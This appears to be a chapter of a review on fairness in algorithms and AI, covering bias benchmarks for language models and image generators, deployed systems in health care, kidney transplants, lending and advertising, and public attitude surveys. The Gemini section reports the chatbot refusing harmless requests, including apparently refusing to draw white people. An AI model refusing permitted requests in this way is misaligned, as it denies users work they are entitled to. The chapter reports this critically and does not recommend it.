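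The same models can show different racial gaps depending on how they are asked to judge people. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time on a five-point scale, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants. When they compared appeals side by side, they ranked Asian claimants 0.07 places lower than white claimants and showed no clear gap between Black and white claimants.

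Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, nearly all the models almost always split the money equally. When the claimants' stories differed too, which made the test harder to recognise, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. The models may have been responding to signs of a test, but Lukk points out that an equal split is also the right answer when the appeals are otherwise identical.

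The reason for a person's need had a much larger effect than race. People whose trouble came from an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more on average than people whose trouble came from their own choices. The prompt contained no instruction to make this distinction, so the models were applying a contested view of who deserves help. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed this effect.

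Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They planned 36 comparisons and, after correcting for that number, found no reliable effect of race or sex in any of them. To check that their method could detect bias, they planted artificial preferences in the data, and they recovered the larger ones. A candidate's place in the list affected rankings about as much as any demographic trait, or more.

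These results are encouraging about newer models, though the rankings for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty. The prompts were also very plain. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with plain prompts either, and gaps appeared only when they added company details. Employers who want to know how a model treats their applicants would have to test it with the prompts they use.

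### Recognising when groups should be treated differently

Most tests of bias in language models reward ignoring group membership. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 of them in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* and found that a model blind to group differences would do well on 32. But the right answer sometimes depends on the group. The American military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Jews.

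Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each. Four descriptive sets ask about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four sets are normative, with answers that depend on values, such as whether a Lakota or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. The correct answer distinguishes between groups in half of each set's questions and treats them alike in the other half.

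They score models on two measures. Difference awareness is how often the model picks the right group when a question calls for a distinction. Contextual awareness measures how well the model limits distinctions to those questions. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, but also favours a group in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75.

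GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b were nearly perfect on older fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on either difference awareness or contextual awareness. Among the ten models tested, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues then added standard instructions to avoid bias, which lowered difference awareness in almost every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. In the law-school experiment, an instruction to ignore race had produced a preference for Black students. Here, similar instructions made models deny facts about inequality, which anyone trying to reduce it would need to know. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences made them distinguish between groups even where they should not have.

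The results on facts should concern everyone, but those on values are harder to interpret. In one normative set, the question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black Americans in certain jobs, and the correct answer is yes where they are underrepresented. Someone who thinks employers need only avoid bias could reasonably answer no. A low score on that set may mean that a model missed a difference, or that its training favoured avoiding bias. Wang and colleagues accept that people can dispute these values and suggest using only the sets that suit a given purpose.

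Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, reran the four normative question sets on ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna. They had each model first decide whether group membership should matter in the situation, and then answer the question. This two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. Giving the models only definitions of equal treatment and difference awareness almost always helped less than the two-step method.

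Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. This cannot be the whole explanation, because giving models the correct answer to the first step did not always improve their final answer. Still, the result suggests that designers should ask a model whether a case calls for equal treatment, rather than tell it to be unbiased and hope it interprets the word as they do.

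### Diversity and historical accuracy in images

Image generators tend to draw doctors as men and nurses as women. A common remedy is to add to the prompt a request for people of different races and sexes. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the errors this introduces into pictures of the past. Errors of this kind led Google to suspend its Gemini image generator in 2024.

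Wan and colleagues asked two image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, to draw the participants in historical events, using 756 combinations of event and role. They used software to classify the faces by race or sex, then compared the results with labels based on Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of racial groups or sexes that the pictures correctly included or correctly left out. In this experiment, the diversity prompt adds that people of any race or sex can have the role.

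| | Plain prompt | Diversity prompt | Diversity prompt with historical facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, race | 65% | 56% | 69% |
| DALL-E 3, sex | 78% | 70% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion, race | 64% | 61% | – |
| Stable Diffusion, sex | 72% | 71% | – |

The diversity prompt made DALL-E 3 clearly less accurate, but the pictures were often wrong without it. With a plain prompt, the pictures showed on average about 1.3 more racial groups, out of seven, than took part in the event. The diversity prompt raised this to 2.2. Some of the excess may come from mistakes by the software that classified the faces.

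For the last column, a language model added information to the prompt from Wikipedia passages about who took part. The resulting pictures were slightly more accurate than those from the plain prompt. So designers can show more varied doctors and farmers without giving up accuracy about the past, if they have a way to tell the two kinds of request apart.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested nine image generators on 60 prompts. Some prompts leave race and sex open, such as "farmer" or "CEO", while others fix one of them, such as "pope" or "samurai". Most of the generators rarely changed a fixed trait but showed too little variety when traits were open. Adobe's Firefly showed the most variety but was more likely to change fixed traits. Friedrich and colleagues then had a language model decide which traits were open and rewrite the prompt accordingly. With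 the rewritten prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 varied open traits more and changed fixed ones less often.

Rewriting the prompt does not settle what to show when a trait is open. For "CEO", the test's target is full diversity, whatever the make-up of the profession. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) proves a trade-off between its measures of factual accuracy and fairness. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers leave some open cases to the user, as Google Translate does when it offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that does not specify sex.

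### Effects on real people

None of these experiments measured how the outputs affected people. Tamkin and colleagues note that they recorded only the model's decision, not what a person who read it would do. A recruiter might ignore the recommendation, follow it without thinking, or correct for a bias that the model does not have. The image tests counted faces and did not measure whether seeing more women in images of chief executives changed anyone's beliefs or plans.

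This gap matters most for the justice aim, which depends on how people's prospects change. Suppose the model in the invented lending example favoured the minority by 12 points, the largest such preference Karvonen and Marks found. The minority's approval rate would rise from 30 to 42 per cent, still well below the majority's 60. A paired test would not show how many of the extra borrowers repaid.

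Tamkin and colleagues call studying models in specific real-world uses the gold standard, but they say it takes a lot of resources and raises privacy and ethical problems.

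## What deployed systems show

Hospitals, lenders and technology companies have changed some of the systems they use after complaints of bias, and researchers have studied a few of the changes. Most of these changes served to avoid bias, and only the American transplant system set out to repair harm it had already done.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites an industry estimate that software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. The algorithm it examines, which Himmelreich and Lim later used as their main example, predicted medical spending instead of illness.

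Outside researchers seldom get to see a commercial algorithm's inputs, scores and results together. Obermeyer and colleagues had all three for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, which automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for extra care. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race, but it predicted health costs, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

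The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the target.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

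Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top-ranked patients. The new top group accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost, so a hospital that wanted only to find expensive patients would have a reason to keep predicting cost.

The study is better known for a larger figure, a rise in the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent if the bias were removed. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation never moved up sicker white patients from below the cutoff, and it used illnesses that a hospital would not yet know about. The 26.7 per cent in the table is therefore a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

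Doctors made the final decision for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2 per cent if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a prediction target that combined illness with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a later version of the product. The reduction came from a trial model run on existing records, so it does not show that any patient got better care.

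People with either aim should welcome the new target. The programme is for sick people, and the old scores were wrong about how sick Black patients were, so they were biased by the programme's own standard. The new target also directs help towards people who have had less care. However, it does not address why hospitals spend less on Black patients, and it gives a Black patient no priority over an equally sick white one. The two aims are easier to reconcile here than in lending, where a high risk score leads to a refusal rather than help.

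### Giving waiting time back to kidney patients

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood by putting a blood test result into a formula. American patients with advanced kidney disease can start building up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls below 20. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, most doctors used formulas that included race and could overestimate the kidney function of Black patients, which delayed when they qualified. Suppose the race term raised a Black patient's estimate by 16 per cent. Someone whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 would get 20.9, and would have to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time.

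In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, required programmes to use a formula without race for everyone joining the list. This prevented new delays but did not help Black patients already on the list whose waiting time had started late. A later rule required transplant centres to adjust that time.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports outcomes as of April 2024 for 274 Black patients who were eligible for an adjustment at one centre.

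| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Got waiting time back | 109 |
| Lacked the laboratory records needed | 104 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained 2.7 years on average. Half of them gained 1.7 years or less, and one gained 21 years.

Removing race from the formula ended a bias, and adjusting the waiting times repaired its effects. The adjustment is a clear example of a reparative policy because it gives specific patients back the waiting time that the old formula took from them. Only Black patients are eligible, but they also need laboratory records showing when they would have qualified under the new formula. That requirement largely answers the objection that group membership is a crude guide to who was wronged.

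People who only want to avoid bias can support the adjustment too, because the transplant system's own rules caused the delay. Moving one patient up the list moves others down, and those patients may object. But it is hard to call this unfair to a patient who was ahead only because the old formula had delayed somebody else.

The main weakness is that some patients' records are missing. A patient who first saw a kidney specialist late, perhaps because of poor access to care, is less likely to have old test results, so the adjustment may miss some of the people whom the health system had treated worst. The study also found that patients who got no time back were more likely to have only recent blood tests from dialysis as evidence.

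Waiting time also affects only part of the inequality in transplants. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure*, which pools earlier studies, finds that Black patients' odds of joining a waiting list are 20 per cent lower than white patients', and their odds of getting a kidney from a living donor are 60 per cent lower. The difference for kidneys from deceased donors is smaller and could be due to chance. The waiting list is for kidneys from deceased donors, so the waiting-time adjustment does little about the largest gap, which is in living-donor transplants.

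### How lenders test their models

American lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about 50 years, and have used algorithms for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders comply. Every interviewee who worked for a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending.

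A lender usually starts by rating how much harm a model could do. Models used to decide who gets a loan, or at what price, get the closest attention. To avoid disparate treatment, staff remove race, sex and obvious proxies for them from the model's inputs. Some lenders keep a red list of forbidden inputs, a yellow list of those that need further study, and a green list of those with a clear connection to credit.

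Lenders also test their riskiest models for disparate impact. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. The single cutoff in the invented lending example approved 30 per cent of the minority and 60 per cent of the majority, so its ratio is 0.5. One institution instead compared a model's predicted default rates for each group with the rates in past records, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the difference between groups. The algorithm in Bank Loan might do badly on the first test, but it would pass the second because its predictions are accurate. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally do not know applicants' race, and many estimate it from surnames and addresses.

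If a test shows a large gap, many lenders look for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. Most remove one input at a time and retrain the model, a method that several interviewees thought no longer worked for complex models. A few described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest of those within 1 or 2 per cent of the desired performance.

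These searches can succeed because two models may be almost equally accurate and still approve different people. In Bank Loan, a search might find a model that approves somewhat more of the minority with little loss of accuracy. That model would not close the gap, because members of the minority in this case are less likely to repay. Fair-lending programmes therefore serve the aim of avoiding bias. As one lawyer told Black and colleagues, "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions."

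Several things limit even this narrower aim:

- **Managers decide.** The fair-lending team only gives advice, and an executive can reject a fairer model as too expensive. Some lenders accept no loss of performance at all. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy was meaningful. Others pointed out that lenders tolerate much bigger losses as a model ages, before they retrain it.
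- **Model builders often can't see the results.** Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build models, because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. An engineer described builders who were told to change a model but not allowed to see the analysis, so they did not know what to change.
- **The tests are narrow.** One engineer said that lenders mostly test for race and sex, although the law protects other groups too. One bank often skipped statistical tests on ordinary models because it was confident it could defend them as common practice.

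Interviewees said lenders do this work mainly because federal examiners inspect them regularly, and that lenders worry less about lawsuits. One said, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." If the interviewees are right, the programmes may shrink now that federal regulators have pulled back from reviewing disparate impact.

The interviews show what lenders say they do, but not how many more people got loans as a result. The sample included nobody from smaller lenders. Some interviewees may also have wanted to make their employers look good, so their complaints about the programmes are more credible than their praise.

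### Who sees job and housing advertisements

An advertiser can aim a job advertisement at both sexes and still reach more men than women. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) ran a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, aimed at adults of both sexes. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men got 45 per cent more views.

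They ruled out several explanations for the gap. Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, so the software had not learned that women were uninterested. Women also used Facebook at least as much as men. The gap did not depend reliably on how many women in a country worked or went to school.

Lambrecht and Tucker think the cause is price. Women make many household purchases, so shops and manufacturers pay more to reach them than to reach men. Software that tries to get the most views for an advertiser's money therefore buys more views from men. This resembles the structural injustice that Young described. A company selling household goods does nothing wrong by bidding for women's attention, but the combined bids make women less likely to hear about a career.

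An advertiser could try to solve the problem by running separate campaigns for men and women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, the platform rejected the advertisement because federal law bars employers from aiming job advertisements at one sex. A rule against disparate treatment therefore blocked a way to give men and women equal access to the information.

The US government later required Facebook's owner, Meta, to change how it delivers housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a court approved a settlement in June 2022 under which Meta paid a $115,054 penalty and developed a Variance Reduction System. Meta has since voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

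*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. For each group, the system compares the group's share of the advertisement's views so far with a baseline, which is the group's share of all the advertisements that eligible users saw on Meta in the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the differences between these shares, ignoring minus signs. If men and women each make up half the baseline, but men have had 40 per cent of the views and women 60, the variance is (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.1, or 10 per cent.

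Meta sells each view in an automatic auction. When an advertisement's audience differs too much from the baseline, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce the variance. The settlement requires a variance of no more than 10 per cent by sex for 91.7 per cent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and by race for 81 per cent. The software that adjusts the bids does not receive individuals' race or sex. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, the effect is the same as if it had used those traits directly.

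To test the system, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, for products from golf to hair care, with a budget of $20 each. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which turned the system on. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system, it was always below 10 per cent and usually below 5. They had to estimate the baseline from the average audience of the treated advertisements, which may have made those advertisements look closer to the baseline than they were. Even so, advertisements for very different products reached audiences with similar racial mixes, which is good evidence that the system works for housing.

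The system changed the audience much less for job and credit advertisements, where no settlement binds Meta. Without the system, Black users accounted for 60 to 65 per cent of the views of the hair-care advertisement. With it, their share was 43 to 44 per cent when the researchers labelled the advertisement as housing, but 55 to 60 per cent when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement.

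On average, the system also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.8 per cent and raised the advertiser's cost per person reached by 12 per cent. In four of six comparisons for the hair-care advertisement, fewer people in both groups saw it, which is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and his colleagues warned about.

Splitting an ad's budget by race and gender worked better than Meta's system. Imana and colleagues spent $5 each on Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and in the great majority of comparisons reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for $20. Advertisers often do not know the race of their audience, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates of race it already makes. *Into the Unknown* (2026) also discusses split budgets as an alternative, and notes that Meta's system applies only to Meta's own platforms.

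The settlement's terms have other gaps. They measure balance by views rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men saw once and one woman saw 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. They also give small and large campaigns equal weight. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculate that Meta could meet the 81 per cent target for race while leaving out the campaigns that account for 79 per cent of all views, though they do not show that Meta has done this.

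Meta's system fits the aim of avoiding bias, because it is designed to match the existing audience rather than favour a group that landlords or lenders have wronged. A designer who wanted to advance justice would probably care more about how many people in that group saw the advertisement, and would have good reason to prefer split budgets. Under either method, people who see an advertisement for a flat may still be unable to afford the rent.

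### Gemini's pictures of the past

In February 2024 Google let its Gemini chatbot draw people. Users soon found that it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Gizmodo (2024) reports outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the chatbot's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people about three weeks after the launch.

Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not show a range, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become far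 more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

Fox Business, in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, reported that the pictures often played down or left out white people. According to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong*, some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw an honest but flawed attempt to show variety. People who want AI to advance justice also had a reason to object, because a picture of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform misleads viewers about who carried out the regime's crimes and whom it persecuted.

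The case is weak evidence against the justice aim, because Google did not give correcting injustice as its reason. Google said it wanted the product to work well for all its users, which people who only want to avoid bias could also support. Neither aim requires a chatbot to refuse requests for pictures of white people. The case is better evidence against applying one rule about diversity to every request, and later laboratory tests suggest that designers can avoid doing so.

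Google did not say in its post how many requests went wrong. Users tend to share the strangest pictures, so a low error rate could have produced the same outrage as a high one.

### The limits of case evidence

Most of these cases became known because something went wrong or because researchers got unusual access. A biased system that nobody can inspect may never come to light, and neither may a correction that works smoothly. The five cases therefore show what can happen, but not how often. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that the willingness of the health-care algorithm's manufacturer to work with them may not be typical.

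Few of the cases have a comparison group. Meta's system has the best test, but the two versions of each advertisement went to different people, so the versions may have faced different competition from other advertisers. The kidney centre's published figures don't show how many of the 109 patients got a kidney sooner than they otherwise would have. Comparing them with the 104 patients who lacked records could mislead, because those patients may also have had worse care. The fair-lending study did not compare lenders that search for alternative models with lenders that don't.

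Researchers also limited their measurements to illnesses at a given score, years of waiting time and views of an advertisement. These matter to people who want to avoid bias, but people who want to advance justice need to know whether patients got healthier and whether families found homes. A hospital chain could measure the effect on health by introducing a corrected score at half of its hospitals, chosen at random, and comparing emergency admissions among Black and white patients a year or two later.

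## What the public prefers

A system that most people consider unfair may not last, however good the arguments for it. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) describe two online experiments in which they asked 1,193 Americans about aims close to avoiding bias and advancing social justice. In one, 598 people read about an algorithm that helps companies choose whom to interview. In the other, 595 read about an algorithm that helps courts decide whom to release on bail.

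### Fair, affirmative and discriminatory algorithms

In each experiment, participants read one of 12 versions, which combined four descriptions of the algorithm with three introductions. In every version the algorithm had learned from past human decisions and gave each person a score. The descriptions differed in how the algorithm treated people with similar qualifications, or similar charges and criminal records. The fair algorithm was equally likely to recommend them whatever their demographic group. The affirmative one was more likely to recommend members of historically marginalised groups, and the discriminatory one favoured members of historically privileged groups. The fourth description did not mention demographic groups. None of the descriptions used the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory".

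"Fair" here means free of disparate treatment, so the algorithm in Bank Loan would probably count as fair.

Participants rated the algorithm's fairness, objectivity and trustworthiness, and their support for its use, each on a seven-point scale. The table shows the differences between average ratings, in points.

| Difference in average rating | Hiring, fairness | Hiring, support | Bail, fairness | Bail, support |
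|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair above affirmative | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Affirmative above discriminatory | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fair above the algorithm with no mention of groups | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The differences of 0.2 and 0.4 for bail could be due to chance, but all the others are reliable. Setting aside variation due to the introductions, the description of the algorithm accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24 per cent for bail, which is a large effect for one paragraph of text.

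### Divisions by politics and race

In the hiring experiment, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm and the more harshly they judged the discriminatory one. Conservatives rated the two about equally. In the bail experiment, participants divided most clearly by race. Participants who were not White rated the affirmative algorithm 0.8 points fairer than White participants did, and supported it 0.9 points more. White participants thought it about as unfair as the discriminatory algorithm. Neither politics nor race reliably affected ratings of the fair algorithm. These divisions were much smaller than the overall effect of how the algorithm was described, and accounted for 2 or 3 per cent of the variation.

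Liberals and racial minorities preferred the fair algorithm to the affirmative one, according to Lima and colleagues' tables, although their summary says these groups "rate affirmative systems as positively as their fair counterparts". In hiring, the fair algorithm's lead was barely smaller among more liberal participants. The estimates imply that the most liberal participants rated it about 1.2 points fairer than the affirmative one and supported it about 0.7 points more. In bail, participants who were not White rated the fair algorithm about 1.4 points fairer and supported it about 1.0 point more. Political and racial groups differed mainly over whether the affirmative algorithm was any better than discrimination.

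The contrast between the two experiments may also be weaker than it looks. Lima and colleagues suggest that race matters more in bail because it dominates American debate about criminal justice, while debate about hiring also concerns gender and sexual orientation. But they analysed the experiments separately and did not test whether the results differed between them. Participants who were more liberal tended to like the affirmative bail algorithm more, and participants who were not White tended to support the affirmative hiring algorithm more, but both patterns could be due to chance. In each experiment, only about 150 people read each description, so the researchers could easily have missed real differences.

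### Telling people about injustice

The introductions tested whether reading about injustice made people more willing to accept an affirmative algorithm. One group read two paragraphs explaining that companies or courts had long favoured privileged groups and that the effects continue today, then rated how fair American hiring or bail decisions are. A second group gave only the fairness ratings, and a third did neither. The introduction had no reliable effect on any rating of any algorithm.

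For hiring, this may be because the paragraphs were not very persuasive. They lowered ratings of hiring procedures by 0.3 points and did not reliably change the other ratings of hiring. Lima and colleagues also recruited the readers a week after the other participants, which makes the comparison less trustworthy. In the bail experiment, which is better evidence, the paragraphs lowered every rating of the bail system by about half a point, yet readers thought no better of the affirmative algorithm. Some people can apparently become more convinced that a system is unjust without wanting an algorithm to correct it.

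Information about consequences may influence people more than information about history. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) found that many people say they prefer algorithms that ignore race and gender, but no longer see this as a moral requirement when it would disadvantage marginalised groups. Computer scientists and lawyers reacted much as the general public did. These results are compatible with those of Lima and colleagues, who told people only that the past had been unjust, whereas Nyarko and colleagues told them what using the information would achieve.

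### Disagreement about who is marginalised

Lima and colleagues think people disagree about affirmative algorithms because they disagree about who is marginalised. They asked participants which groups came to mind as historically marginalised in their country. About 82 per cent named a racial group, 23 per cent women or men, 16 per cent poor people and 13 per cent LGBTQ+ people. In both experiments, each step towards the liberal end of a five-point scale raised the odds of naming a racial group by more than half. In the bail experiment, White participants had about 45 per cent lower odds of naming one than other participants.

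The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Liberals in the hiring experiment, and participants who were not White in the bail experiment, were more likely to name marginalised groups and were also more favourable to affirmative algorithms. But Lima and colleagues did not test whether individuals who named more groups also gave higher ratings.

Other results fit the explanation badly. In the hiring experiment, women and non-binary people had three times the odds that men had of naming women or men as marginalised, yet they rated the affirmative algorithm no higher than men did. In the bail experiment, 84 per cent of participants named a racial group as marginalised, but on average they rated the affirmative algorithm hardly better than the discriminatory one. Many of them must have accepted that some group had been wronged and still objected to giving it priority. They disagree with supporters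 of affirmative algorithms about the remedy, much as advocates of the two aims disagree with each other.

### What the descriptions left out

Lima and colleagues deliberately did not name the groups, so that participants would rely on their own ideas. One person may have pictured an algorithm that helps Black applicants and another an algorithm that helps women, so their ratings are hard to compare.

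The descriptions also left out the downsides: how many people would lose an interview, whether a less qualified applicant could displace a better one, and whether more defendants would reoffend. Participants also did not learn how large a gap between groups would remain under the fair algorithm. Someone who liked that algorithm might change their mind on hearing that it recommended one group twice as often as another.

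The wording may also have lowered support for the affirmative algorithm. Participants read that it "was found to be prioritizing" certain groups, which sounds like a fault an auditor had discovered. People might respond better to a company that openly adopted such a policy and gave its reasons.

### Which measures people prefer

Most other studies are about people's views of statistical measures of fairness rather than affirmative algorithms. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how people judge the fairness of algorithms and found that preferences vary greatly with the situation.

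In one of those studies, from 2019, Srivastava and colleagues asked people to judge predictions of crime and skin cancer. Most people's choices matched equal selection rates better than equal error rates. For *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues had 502 online workers each compare two flawed models for bail decisions. According to Starke and colleagues, the workers preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. That preference favours ProPublica's way of judging COMPAS, but the experiment did not test predictive value, the measure Northpointe preferred.

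In lending, by contrast, Americans in most conditions thought it fairest to divide money in proportion to applicants' repayment rates, according to *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018). Participants read about a loan officer with $50,000 and two applicants who each wanted all of it. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it proportionally, which would mean about $31,800 and $18,200 for applicants with rates of 70 and 40 per cent. The preference for the proportional split held both among 200 people who didn't know the applicants' race and among another 1,800 who knew it. Saxena and colleagues call this split "calibrated fairness", but it is unrelated to the calibration of scores.

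Race changed some of the other ratings. When one applicant's repayment rate was far higher, participants thought it fairer to give that applicant all the money than to split it equally, but only if that applicant was Black. When the rates were 70 and 40 per cent, they thought an equal split fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, but only if that applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues see some support for affirmative action in these results, but the support is limited because none of the options gave more money to the applicant with the worse record.

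People also seem to care about why groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most with some technical knowledge, about software that detects cancer in two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88 per cent accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78 per cent accurate. Participants then rated three possible final systems: one with 88 per cent accuracy for both races, one with 83 per cent for both, and one that kept the original gap.

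On average, participants rated the system that kept the gap as the fairest. This is surprising, because 88 per cent for both would be better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues think people used the original figures as a reference point. The preference for keeping the gap was weaker when the race with better results also had more training data, so participants may have been less willing to accept a gap they could blame on data collection. The study did not include a gap caused by past injustice, which is the kind at issue in Bank Loan.

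In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight social work students and four parents about software that predicts which children are at high risk of abuse. In each interview, which lasted about 90 minutes, they asked whether each of three fairness standards should apply to traits such as the child's age and the family's race. Participants endorsed equal error rates in 67 per cent of their answers, equal rates of high-risk predictions in 43 per cent, and leaving the trait out of the model in 42 per cent.

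The 12 participants split evenly over whether to leave out race. One feared that including it would allow systemic racism, while another wanted the system to give priority to people of colour because they need more help. Some families might not see that priority as help, since a high score can lead to an investigation. Percentages from only 12 people are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, but the interviews show that people who want to reduce racism can support or oppose the use of race.

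These studies do not show that the public prefers one measure. They offered different options to different kinds of people in different settings. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, notes that researchers have no standard way of asking about fairness, which makes it hard to generalise even between studies of the same question. People may respond as much to how a policy is described as to the policy itself. For example, the single cutoff in the lending example treats applicants with equal scores the same, which most of Lima and colleagues' participants would probably like, but it selects the groups at different rates, which many of Srivastava's participants would probably reject.

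The evidence also comes mostly from the United States. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, 23 took place in the United States alone, and only a few included people outside Western democracies. In one of those few, people considered an algorithm unfair mainly when its data left out or misrepresented some groups. Lima and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in countries with different laws and attitudes on affirmative action. Their sample does not represent the United States either, since it came from an online panel and leaned liberal.

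### What public opinion can decide

Majority approval does not make an aim just. Starke and colleagues cite two studies in which people judged an algorithm fairer when it benefited them, and most voters may not belong to the groups that an affirmative algorithm would help. A survey also cannot show whether a disagreement is reasonable in the sense public justification requires, because nobody knows which respondents would keep their views if they reasoned flawlessly.

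Public opinion affects whether a system can work. According to Starke and colleagues, job applicants who think a hiring algorithm is unfair are less interested in working for the company, and some are more likely to consider suing it. Students who think an admissions algorithm is unfair are more willing to protest. These are mostly stated intentions, and people may do less than they say. Still, a bank in the United States that adopts an affirmative algorithm should expect more opposition than one that promises to treat similar applicants alike.

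Opponents may also know something that the designers have missed. Cheng and colleagues describe a tool for setting school hours in Boston that was meant to cut busing costs and improve racial equity. The proposed hours would have burdened families at several schools, especially poorer parents who could not change their working hours. The city did not adopt the tool, which lacked the support it needed. The objections were evidence about the plan's justice as well as its popularity, because it would have hurt some of the people a more equal system ought to help.

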